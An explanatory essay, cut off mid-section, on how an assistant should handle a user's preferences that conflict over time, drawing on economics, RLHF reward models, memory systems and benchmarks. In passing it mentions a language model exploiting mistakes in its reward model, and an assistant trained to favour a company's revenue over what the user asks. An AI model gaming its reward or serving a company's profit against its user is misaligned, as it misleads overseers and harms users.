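# When One Person's Preferences Contradict Each Other Over Time

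## What it means for a person's preferences to conflict over time

A person's preferences conflict over time when the person ranks the same options in opposite orders on different occasions. Economists and philosophers have long worried about this, and it has become a practical problem for anyone who builds software that learns what people want and acts on it, such as an assistant that remembers its users or a recommender system that picks the next video.

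In January, a user tells an assistant that can place orders, "don't let me order takeaway on weekdays". At 10 pm on a Tuesday in March, the same user asks it to order takeaway. The assistant still has the January instruction in memory, and the user may well have meant both requests. It can place the order, refuse, stall or ask. The right choice depends on why the two requests conflict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". In January the user preferred a weekday evening without takeaway to one with it, and in March the user preferred the evening with takeaway. This is a preference reversal if the options themselves are unchanged, but a takeaway after a twelve-hour working day may not be the same option as a takeaway after an idle one.

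When the user said "Don't let me" in January, they were giving an instruction about a later request they already expected to make, whereas "I've gone off takeaway" would have been a report about their tastes. The instruction comes close to a precommitment, an arrangement made now to limit one's own later choices, so the user has in a sense told the assistant in advance how to handle the Tuesday request.

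### Five explanations of one order

The conflict may simply be a mistake. Perhaps the user said "weekdays" in January and meant "weekends", or typed the March request into the wrong window. Random errors like these have no consistent direction, so more evidence corrects them. A confirmation screen showing the restaurant and price will catch a mistaken order, and in a large set of judgments the errors roughly cancel out.

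The conflict can also come from how or when somebody asked the question. Suppose the January sentence answered a set-up screen that asked, "Which habits would you like help with this year?" Many people will name a habit in the first week of January. Or suppose the March request followed a notification with a photograph of noodles and a discount code. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about people who judge model outputs for a living, gives the standard illustration from psychology, in which a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices though the information is identical. Collecting more answers to the same question does not help here, because the error is in the same direction every time. The assistant needs to ask a different, neutral question, perhaps in more than one wording, and should put less weight on the answer the original wording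 prompted.

The conflict may also come from temptation. Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so that people abandon a plan made in advance when the time comes to follow it. Economists model it with a discount that is steep over the first short delay and shallower after that. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a nearby fast-food restaurant changes what somebody wants to eat right now without changing their wish to be healthy. On this reading, the user will regret Tuesday's order on Wednesday morning, and the January instruction was meant for just this situation. The helpful response is to hold the order back, or at least to add an obstacle, such as a reminder of the January instruction or a twenty-minute wait.

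The user may instead have changed their mind. This can come from a change in beliefs or a change in tastes or values, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two kinds separately. A user who gave up takeaway to save money and then got a raise in February cares about the same things as before but now believes they can afford takeaway. A user who no longer wants to become a good cook has changed what they value. Either way, the January rule is now a superseded preference, one the person no longer holds. The assistant should order the food and retire the rule so that the same argument does not come up again next Tuesday. Storing the reason may still be useful, since the first user's old preference will probably return if the raise falls through. The assistant can also retire the rule without deleting it. *HabitusMem* (2026), which describes a memory design for agents built on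 language models, argues for marking a preference as withdrawn and keeping the record, because an agent with no trace of the withdrawn preference cannot recognise it when it comes up again in different wording.

The user's preference may also not have changed. In January the user may have meant "except when I work late" and left it out, as people generally leave out exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a dinner guest takes an apple when there is also an orange, but declines the apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. She is following one rule of politeness, though she looks inconsistent to an observer who records only the fruit. When a user has left a condition unstated, the assistant should place the order and keep the rule, with the exception added. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026)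 formally describes cases where each remembered preference holds only within its own range of contexts, the ranges do not overlap, and the request omits the fact that would show which range applies, which at 10 pm is whether the user has just got in from work.

Temptation and a changed mind can lead a user to say the same words at the same hour, but they call for opposite actions. A changed mind and an unstated condition both justify ordering tonight. The following Tuesday, though, a user who has changed their mind expects no objection, while a user with an unstated condition expects the rule to hold. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, lists both possible mistakes, failing to confine a preference to its context and failing to update it after a change, and warns that they become systematic errors over months of use.

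Later evidence would help separate the explanations. If the user was tempted, the new preference should appear around the meal and fade by breakfast. If they really changed their mind, it should still be there when they plan next week's dinners. If it depends on an unstated condition, it should vary with their working hours, and if it was a slip, it should follow no pattern. Very little of this evidence is available at 10 pm, and an assistant could look up only some of it. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) separates questions by who has the authority to answer them. An outside source can settle whether a restaurant is open, but only the user can settle what they meant.

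More than one explanation can also apply to the same person. Yang and colleagues describe users who adopt a habit, struggle with it, abandon it and try again, without settling. Such a user might break a rule on Tuesday, decide by Thursday that the rule was silly, and resolve to follow it again in April. The assistant could not tell from any single entry in its memory which phase they were in.

### Stated, revealed and aspirational preferences

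A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A revealed preference is what their choices, such as clicks or purchases, suggest they want. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without reference to the mind. In the simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person who picked X from a set of options that included Y.

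That definition gives an odd result for people who contradict themselves. Someone who cooks on Monday and orders in on Tuesday, with both options open on both evenings, has picked each over the other, so the definition counts them as indifferent between the two, even though they didn't feel indifferent on either evening.

Economists have often ranked revealed preferences above stated ones. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives the usual reasons, which are that what people say may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the questioner hopes to hear. Ashton and Franklin note that revealed preferences also have a weakness, because people can choose only among the options available to them. A user who orders noodles at 10 pm because the fridge is empty reveals little about what they would choose if they had more options.

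An aspirational preference is what a person would like to want or choose. Some papers call it an ideal preference. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reader who would ideally want even-handed, well-researched political reporting but is drawn to sensational opinion pieces. Aspirational preferences are a kind of meta-preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin describe a person who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, which they classify as a guilty pleasure.

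Philosophers also describe "ideally considered" preferences, a more demanding concept than aspirational preferences. These are the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. A person can't simply report them, as they can their aspirations, because they have never been in those conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to infer them from the person's current preferences.

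These categories do not match neatly with the January instruction and the March request. The January instruction is a stated preference and very likely an aspirational one. The March request is also stated, and it becomes a revealed preference once the order goes through. A designer who decides to trust what users say over what they do therefore still has to decide what to do about the takeaway, because the user stated both preferences.

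### From pairwise judgments to a reward model

Contradictory preferences can also enter much earlier, while developers are training the assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human judgments of its outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps.

Developers start by training a language model to follow instructions. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator, a person paid to compare or rate outputs, marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Some interfaces also let the annotator say how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly discard that detail and keep only the prompt, the chosen answer and the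 rejected answer.

From these records the developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people prefer. They take a language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place one that produces a single number, the reward. For a given prompt, answer A gets the reward r_A and answer B gets r_B. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the two numbers into a probability:

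P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Equal rewards give A a 50% probability of being chosen. If A leads by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if A leads by 3, it is about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model, one batch of comparisons at a time, so that the formula assigns a higher probability to the choices the annotators made. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, recommends reading rewards only as comparisons and rankings.

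In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. The reward model now stands in for the annotators, so training can lead the language model to exploit any mistake in it. RLHF is today one part of a longer process called post-training. In Lambert's account, it deals mostly with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

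The formula assumes one fixed reward for each answer to a given prompt and treats variation as noise. Suppose an annotator sees the same pair a hundred times and picks A on 73 of them. The best-fitting reward gap between A and B is then about 1, and the other 27 choices count as random error. Lambert describes observed preferences in this model as "a noisy reflection" of underlying strengths, and remarks elsewhere in the book that human preferences drift constantly. All 27 choices may have come from late sessions, or from the weeks after the annotator changed their mind about long answers, but the formula has no term for the hour or the date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions: that a single number can capture a preference, that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that the judgments are independent of one another, with no differences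 between annotators.

The formula really describes only one of the five explanations of the takeaway order, the slip. It can also account for an otherwise unstated condition if the prompt mentions it, because the reward depends on the prompt. If the user writes "I've just got in from work", the same answer can earn a different reward. The formula can account for temptation or a changed mind only if somebody puts the circumstances into the text.

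Ghafouri and colleagues doubt two earlier assumptions in RLHF, that the annotator has a preference and that the task captures it. They sort annotators' answers into four kinds and would handle each differently. Genuine preferences are suitable for training. Constructed preferences, which people form when asked, are a weak signal and should be used with caution. When an answer is an artifact of the measurement, developers should fix the question or screen the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or give less weight to non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no view on the matter.

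### Four positions and where they part

One position is to follow the latest preference, because the person making the request now has the authority to make it. *CALM* (2026), a memory system for language agents, applies a version of this by giving priority to the newest supported update when older and newer memories conflict. A second position is to point out the conflict and let the user settle it. A third is to infer from the whole record a steadier preference underlying the contradictory statements and act on that, even against the current request if necessary. A fourth is that there is often no settled preference to find, because people construct their answers when asked.

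The deepest disagreement is over whether a user has a definite preference before anyone asks. Inferring a preference from the user's past behavior assumes that they do. Asking the user seems to assume less, but if the question helps form the preference, a hungry person may express different preferences when asked "are you sure?" than when asked "the usual?", and neither answer would be truer than the other.

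Even if there is such a fact, somebody has to decide whether to follow the user's January preference or the March one. The January user was calm and thinking about the whole year, while the March user knows what the day has been like and is the one who will go without dinner.

The right response also depends heavily on how well a system can tell the five explanations apart. Holding back the order is kind to a user who is giving in to temptation but insulting to one who has changed their mind. An assistant that often confuses the two would do better with a simpler rule.

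The positions also weigh errors differently. Li and colleagues favour the weaker commitment when the case is close, because a wrong entry in long-term memory can distort later behaviour, while an unnecessary question is at least visible. They call this an assumption and do not measure the harm from either error. The assumption seems reasonable for one user and one dinner. But in RLHF, developers usually cannot go back and ask the annotator what they meant, and how the reward model handles the contradiction affects everyone who uses the finished model.

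## The case for following the latest preference

On this view, the assistant should order the noodles because the user is asking for them now and it is the user's dinner. The economist Robert Sugden makes the most developed philosophical argument for this view. He accepts that people's preferences are often inconsistent and asks whether there is still a reason to respect them.

### The opportunity argument

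Economists usually judge how a policy affects a person by that person's own preferences, provided the preferences are coherent and stable under reflection. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, calls these "considered" preferences and doubts that people always have them. He reports that when people face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, they choose differently the second time in about 25% of cases. He also describes an experiment in which people heard an annoying noise and then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. Before they named it, the experimenters asked each person about a hypothetical payment made up of the first three digits of their social security number. People with above-median numbers asked for 60% more than people with below-median numbers.

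Sugden thinks people like this can still care about getting what they want. In his example, he goes into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passes a cabinet of chilled, sweet drinks. He normally dislikes sweet drinks, but he buys one, and he supposes he would have walked past if the cans had been on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is unconsidered, but on reflection he still values being free to act on such preferences. The rest of his argument depends on that considered judgment.

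Sugden tests whether the idea is coherent by imagining a man called Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11. The ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and before the draw Joe can sell it back for £9. His mood on each occasion is random. When he is unhappy he likes risk and would rather have the ticket than £11, but when he is happy he would rather have £9 than the ticket. If Joe is unhappy first and happy later, he buys the ticket, sells it, and ends up £2 poorer with no ticket. In either mood, he would rather have made neither trade than both.

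It may seem that somebody should take away one of Joe's options. Sugden compares three versions of the problem, starting with Joe unhappy, and gives each outcome a utility for each mood. The expected utilities are:

| Judged by | Free to buy and sell | Can buy but not sell | Cannot buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy Joe | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Happy Joe | -1.5 | -2 | 0 |

Unhappy Joe wants to stop happy Joe from selling, and happy Joe wants to stop unhappy Joe from buying. Neither of them ranks the free version first, and no weighted average of their preferences does either. Asking which mood Joe identifies with doesn't help, because he would then have to disown one of his two choices as weakness of will.

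Sugden proposes judging from the standpoint of a continuing person, who is just Joe over time, whatever his mood. This Joe takes responsibility for all of his choices. He wanted to buy the ticket when he bought it, and he wanted to sell it when he sold it. He can admit that he lost £2 without blaming somebody else. He values the opportunity to act on his preferences as he feels them, and the free version gives him the most opportunity.

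Sugden also puts this formally. Let x be never buying the ticket, y buying and then selling it, and z buying and keeping it. Write v ≥ w when Joe would rank v at least as high as w in every mood he might be in. Menus of options are then ranked by this rule:

R ≥ S if and only if, for every v in S, there is some w in R with w ≥ v

Joe prefers x to y in both moods, so adding y to a menu that already contains x adds nothing. But he prefers y to z when happy and z to y when unhappy, so the menu {y, z} is strictly better than {z} alone. The same rule applies one level up, to Joe's first choice, which is between menus:

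{{x}, {y, z}} > {{x}, {z}} > {{x}}

The free version ranks first, the version without selling second and the version without buying last. This ranking was inevitable, because a rule of this form can never rank a menu below one that has only some of the same options. The formal argument therefore shows that Joe can value his freedom without contradicting himself, but it doesn't give anyone who doesn't already value freedom a reason to do so. Sugden claims no more than that, and accepts that his view "may not be to everyone's taste".

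*How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* extends the argument to an economy in which people store goods from one period to the next and have preferences that conflict over time. It concludes that competitive markets still give people the most opportunity to get what they want, through voluntary exchanges between a person's earlier and later "selves". Thoma (2020) places Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) in the contractarian tradition, in which rules and institutions must be justifiable to each person who lives under them. Thoma also mentions autonomy, and humility about how well we can know what is good for somebody else, as reasons to defer to people. Both reasons can apply even if the person is wrong about their own good.

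An assistant differs importantly from a market. The shop that sold Sugden a drink had never agreed to help him avoid sugar, but the January user asked the assistant for exactly that help. Sugden gives this request surprisingly little weight. He concludes in a footnote that, for the continuing person, an opportunity to constrain oneself has zero value. Many people who make advance commitments would disagree.

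### Practical reasons for the rule

A designer could reject Sugden's philosophy and still want the assistant to follow the latest request, because the user usually has better information in March than in January. In March they know what the day was like, what is in the fridge and how much money they have, which they could only guess at in January. They probably also remember making the January rule. They still have all this information when they are hungry, though hunger may distort how they weigh it.

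The latest request is also the easiest to verify. If the assistant isn't sure what the user means by "the usual", it can ask, but nobody can go back and ask the January user whether "weekdays" included public holidays. An auditor can also compare the user's latest request with what the assistant did, but would have much more trouble checking a claim that the user really wanted something else.

The companies that run assistants have interests of their own. Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel a streaming subscription, and the assistant has a record of the user praising the service last spring. If the assistant may decide which statement reflects the user's real preference, the company can train it to favor the profitable one. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to optimizing its models' responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".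 If assistants had to follow the latest request, it would be easier to tell whether a company keeps such a promise.

The rule doesn't remove the conflict of interest, though. It keeps a system from ignoring a user's requests but does little to keep the system from prompting them. A delivery company that can't override what the user asks for at 10 pm can still send a photograph of noodles at 9:55.

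### OpenAI's rule for conflicting instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains a version of this rule. It ranks instructions by source, starting with OpenAI's own root rules, followed by system-level rules, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions and default guidelines. Within the same level, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. Within a single conversation, the later request for takeaway would therefore override the earlier instruction not to order any.

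There are exceptions. The model should disregard an instruction it suspects is a mistake. If it can't tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, using common-sense cues such as the time between messages. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarizes the order of precedence within a level as explicit over implicit, then later over earlier. On that reading, a user cancels an explicit January rule by asking for noodles in March, but not by lingering over restaurant listings.

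The rule is harder to apply when the January instruction comes from an earlier conversation and reaches the model through its memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the harm that stored memories can do, reports that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to add a fixed set of memories to the model's context at the start of each conversation, and it describes this text as part of the system context. OpenAI gives each instruction the authority of the message that contains it, so on a literal reading an old preference copied into a system message would outrank the user's current request. OpenAI is very unlikely to intend this. But if the memory counted as quoted text, it would have no authority, and there would be no point in telling the assistant anything in January.

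OpenAI has since revised the document. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October 29, 2026 update with clearer guidance on subjects including human intent, memory and personalization.

### What memory systems do with the old preference

An assistant can follow the March request for tonight's dinner and still keep the January rule on file. Whether it keeps the rule makes a large difference to next Tuesday's dinner.

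Mem0 is a widely studied memory system that developers can add to an assistant. In its original design (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025), a language model extracts the facts that seem worth keeping after each exchange. For each new fact, the system finds the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses whether to add the fact as a new memory, update an existing memory with complementary details, delete a memory that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. If the model extracts "wants takeaway on Tuesday" from the March request and compares it with the January rule, it may well delete the rule, which was a resolution for the whole year, because of one dinner. The paper also describes a version that stores facts as a graph and marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them, so that the system can still reason about the past.

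In *Uni-Mem* (2026), the update operation replaces the text of a memory when the user corrects the stored fact or a newer fact supersedes it. *MemBuilder* (2026) separates a core memory, which holds the user's identity and preferences, from an episodic memory of dated events. The model replaces outdated text in the core memory, but it adds new events to the episodic memory and leaves the old versions in place. With this design, an assistant could stop applying the January rule and still know that the user once had it.

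Mem0 stopped overwriting old memories in April 2026. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (Mem0, 2026) explains that updates sometimes erased key details of the original fact and deletions sometimes removed information that later turned out to be relevant. In its example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and an assistant that remembers only San Francisco won't understand a reference to the user's old neighborhood. The new version only adds memories, so the old fact stays next to the new one. *Mem0*, a May 2026 outside review of the open-source code, confirms the change.

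The newest preference can still take priority under this design, but this now happens when the assistant looks something up. According to its documentation, Mem0 ranks relevant and current information higher at that point. Mem0 also gives a small boost to memories that the assistant has accessed recently and gradually lowers the ranking of idle ones. If the assistant looks up the January rule every time the user mentions dinner, the rule will keep its boost however long ago the user stated it.

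Mem0's own test results suggest that keeping everything helps it answer questions about updated facts, where its score on the LongMemEval benchmark rose from 79.5 to 93.6. Contradictions remain difficult. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of up to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), the new version scored about 90 for following preferences but only 32.5 for resolving contradictions.

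### Benchmarks that count the newest preference as correct

Researchers who test memory systems have to decide which answer is correct when a user's preferences conflict. In two benchmarks from 2026, the correct answer mostly follows the newest preference. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that give old memories too much influence. In one of its five tasks, a simulated user states a preference and later changes it in a dialogue of about ten turns, then asks a question that depends on it. One user dislikes music theory at first but later wants to study chord progressions and analyze songs. The correct answer recommends beginner-friendly theory resources, and an answer that avoids theory counts as following an outdated memory.

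Given the whole dialogue, the small model Qwen3-8B answered correctly 28% of the time and followed the outdated preference 56% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much better, at 78% and 16%. When it had to rely on the memory system Mem0 instead of the whole dialogue, its accuracy fell to 57% and its use of outdated preferences rose to 41%. Failure to find the new preference explains only some of the errors. Another memory system, A-Mem, retrieved both the old and the new preference in almost 99% of cases, but Qwen3-8B answered only 24% of those correctly.

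These results show that models often fail to apply the rule, but not that the rule is right, because Xiang and colleagues wrote the dialogues so that the new preference replaces the old one. They also don't recommend relying on recency alone. They want memory systems to record whether each old preference is still active, has been replaced or contradicted, or is only of historical interest.

*VehicleMemBench* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between preferences that have changed and records that were wrong. The benchmark simulates a car shared by three people and contains 500 requests, each with a history of more than 80 events. The assistant has to adjust settings such as the seats, lights and navigation, and it succeeds only if the final settings match the target. In 90 of the requests, a person's preference has changed over time, which Chen and colleagues call a state shift.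 The assistant should keep both the old and the new preference and give priority to the latest. In another 62, the person has pointed out that an earlier record was wrong, and the assistant should remove that record and never use it again.

In the takeaway example, "I don't need that rule any more" is a state shift, while "I said weekdays but I meant weekends" is an error correction. The assistant should follow the latest statement in both cases, but if it always deletes the earlier statement, or never does, it will get one of them wrong.

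In tests by Chen and colleagues, performance depended heavily on how a system stored its memories. Gemini 3 Pro Preview completed 90% of the state-shift requests when given the correct memory. It completed 49% with a simple list of keys and values, such as a person's name and their preferred panel color, and 71% with Supermemory, which stores more context. For error corrections, the scores were 89%, 67% and 74%, in the same order.

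### Three objections

The rule works well for the takeaway order if the user has changed their mind. It is open to objections if one of the other explanations of the order is correct.

The March request may be a slip, perhaps an accidental tap on a suggestion. Defenders of the rule can point out that the user only has to say so, because the correction then becomes the latest request. This works as long as the user notices before the kitchen starts cooking. OpenAI's version of the rule also excludes suspected mistakes. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with actions that are difficult to reverse, and an assistant can show a confirmation screen while still following the user's latest preference.

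Sugden's figure of 25% makes the objection stronger. If people reverse so many of their choices within minutes, the latest choice is partly chance, and an average over many evenings might be a better guide to what the user likes. Sugden can accept this, because he doesn't treat a choice as evidence of a deeper preference. For him, somebody who asks for noodles and gets what they usually like instead has lost an opportunity, even if the assistant guessed their tastes very well.

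The March request may also apply only under certain conditions. If the user wants takeaway only after working late, an assistant that treats the request as a new general preference will offer takeaway every quiet Tuesday. Xiang and colleagues include a similar case in another of their tasks, where a user who normally wants the cheapest way to travel is planning a trip with tired parents and knee pain. The user's words can be just as unclear about scope. *Text2Mem* (2025), a proposal for a standard language of memory operations, gives the example "I'd rather not bring up anything about lunch for now". A system might delete the memories about lunch, hide them or rank them lower, and it has to guess how long "for now" lasts.

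Defenders of following the latest preference can best reply that it applies only to what the user has asked for, which is takeaway tonight. An add-only memory makes it easier to leave the January rule in place, since it keeps both statements and their dates. This reply justifies following the latest preference for the order itself.

The case for following the latest preference is less convincing for the following weeks, because the assistant has to work out when each preference applies and can't do so from the dates alone. Chen and colleagues tested Mem0 and Supermemory with two models on five kinds of preference, and every combination scored lowest on preferences that depend on a condition.

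Finally, the request may come from a state that the person disowns, and Sugden accepts that this happens. For example, someone who enjoys moderate drinking but knows that it impairs their judgment may support a law that stops people from making serious long-term decisions while drunk. Sugden suggests treating a choice made in such a state as if another person had made it, an "alien" self at odds with the continuing person. He regards these cases as exceptions and leaves them out of his main argument.

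Sugden's defenders can add that only the person concerned can disown a preference. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein favor policies that nudge people towards choices that leave them better off "as judged by themselves". In later work, Sugden objects that they barely explain how anyone is to discover those judgments. An assistant that overrides a request because the user is "not really themselves" at 10 pm has the same problem.

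This is a strong reply for a user who orders more takeaway than a doctor would advise. That user hasn't disowned the preference, and the assistant has no standing to disown it for them. The reply is much weaker for the user who said "don't let me" in January, because those words look like a disavowal made in advance. A defender could say that the user remembers the rule and has withdrawn it by asking anyway, but a user who was giving in to temptation would also remember the rule and ask anyway.

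## The case for pointing out the conflict and asking

The argument for asking is that the user can usually explain why the January instruction and the March request conflict, while the assistant can only guess. The assistant should therefore show the user both statements and let them decide.

The assistant could send a short message: "In January you asked me not to let you order takeaway on weekdays. Shall I order tonight and keep the rule, order and drop the rule, or cancel?" A user who tapped the wrong button will cancel. One who has changed their mind will drop the rule, and one who always meant to allow takeaway after late shifts will order and keep the rule, and can add the exception. The answer also settles whether the rule applies next Tuesday, which simply following the latest request would not.

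Asking leaves the decision to the user, so it avoids most of Sugden's objections to overriding people, and it still gives the January instruction some weight. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) discusses a definition by the economist Itzhak Gilboa that fits this approach. Gilboa considers a person's behavior rational if they don't want to change it after someone confronts them with an analysis of it. By that standard, the March order is a mistake only if the user thinks so after seeing both statements together.

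All this assumes people can do something useful with a contradiction once they see it. Economists have been testing this assumption since the 1950s, mostly with gambles.

### Showing people their own contradictions

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais used a lunch break to put two hypothetical choices to Leonard Savage, who was there to present his theory of rational choice. It helps to picture gambles of the kind Allais used as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

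| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under gambles 1 and 2, and the same under gambles 3 and 4, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the remaining tickets the two choices are identical, so Savage's preferences broke an axiom of his own theory. He later switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answer.

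Many people don't react as Savage did. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave 29 people hypothetical choices like these, then showed them written arguments for and against what they had chosen. Few of those who had broken the axiom changed their answers. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) notes that later experiments with modern methods confirmed the result. Losing money may be more persuasive than reading an argument. Chu and Chu (1990) found that one kind of preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, faded once it cost them money.

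In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which of six rules they wanted to follow. One was consistency, which requires anyone who picks A over B to do so every time. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the rule determine their choice in a later gamble with real money or to choose for themselves. They made the same decision about the opposite of each rule, such as picking B over A after picking A over B. They adopted the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10%.

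The participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to tempt them to break the rules. People who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, so wanting to follow a rule didn't make people better at following it.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict on screen, with the rule next to the choices that broke it. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict in place 37% of the time. For the consistency rule, which is closest to the takeaway example, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 79% of 52 conflicts, and nobody dropped it. But the session lasted about an hour, so participants had little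 reason to change their tastes during it.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without asking them to adopt rules beforehand. They presented the same choice in more than one form, for instance as a two-stage gamble and as the equivalent one-stage gamble. When a student's answers differed, they showed both on the next screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing each time. The student could change one answer, both or neither.

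Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and went through it again. Their rate of inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. Their rate of circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

### Does the question uncover a preference or create one?

People who resolve a contradiction may be reporting what they wanted all along or giving the answer they think the questioner wants. Benjamin and colleagues tried to check for this by asking students, in about half of the prompts, to reconsider answers that were already consistent. The returning students changed those answers only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent ones, so a request to reconsider was not enough by itself to make them change.

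Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the choices. The estimated variation from random error fell by 70% over the two sessions, while the students' average appetite for risk showed no systematic change. Both results fit the idea that the questions reduced random error in how the students expressed a preference they already had. But showing people an inconsistency also hints that they should fix it, and Benjamin and colleagues accept that no experiment of this kind can avoid that pressure entirely.

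A second experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck suggests that the pressure can be strong. They recruited 500 people online and tested just one rule, the independence axiom, which is closely related to the axiom Savage broke. People who had adopted this rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time. The rate was the same for the rule's nonsensical opposite. Many people seem to have gone along with whichever rule was on the screen. Participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the real rule about twice as often as they dropped it, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

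In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the original laboratory data one rule at a time. They tested whether people changed their choices more readily to fit the real rule than to fit its opposite. They found a reliable difference for only two of the six rules: transitivity, which rules out circular preferences, and the rule that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. They confirmed the second result with 451 new participants, though the effect was smaller. Consistency showed no reliable difference, but that comparison was weak because the data contained only seven conflicts with its opposite.

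Herweg and colleagues redesigned the experiment to make it more neutral. They left out the nonsensical rules and called each real rule a "choice assistant". They also used gambles in which a person might sensibly break a rule, for example to avoid regretting a missed win. The 237 participants could revisit every choice that a rule applied to, including those that had followed it. A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person rejected the rule and went on breaking it. Of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

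This looks like the reverse of Nielsen and Rehbeck's result, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Herweg and colleagues included people who had never adopted the rule, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had. Herweg and colleagues also changed several features at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that what people do about a contradiction depends heavily on how it is presented.

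Even a sincere revision may not recover an older preference. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage's change of mind was legitimate reasoning, but that it doesn't support the idea that people have hidden, consistent preferences which an expert could find by removing their errors. In their example, a person chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. At least one of these choices must change for the person to be consistent, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

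In the takeaway conflict, too, the assistant can establish that the January and March statements clash, but the clash doesn't show which one to follow. This hardly matters for tonight's dinner, because a user who has seen both statements is entitled to decide on the spot. It matters more for the assistant's memory. If the assistant records "doesn't really want takeaway" after one answer to one question, it treats an answer that its own wording helped produce as a lasting fact about the user. It would do better to store the question with the answer.

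### Noticing a conflict worth asking about

An assistant can ask only about conflicts it notices. BEAM, the benchmark on which Mem0 did poorly at resolving contradictions, tests part of the ability to notice them. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) built it from 100 synthetic conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens each, and had a language model plant contradictory statements in them. At the end of each conversation, the assistant must answer two questions that require it to detect and reconcile inconsistent statements made far apart.

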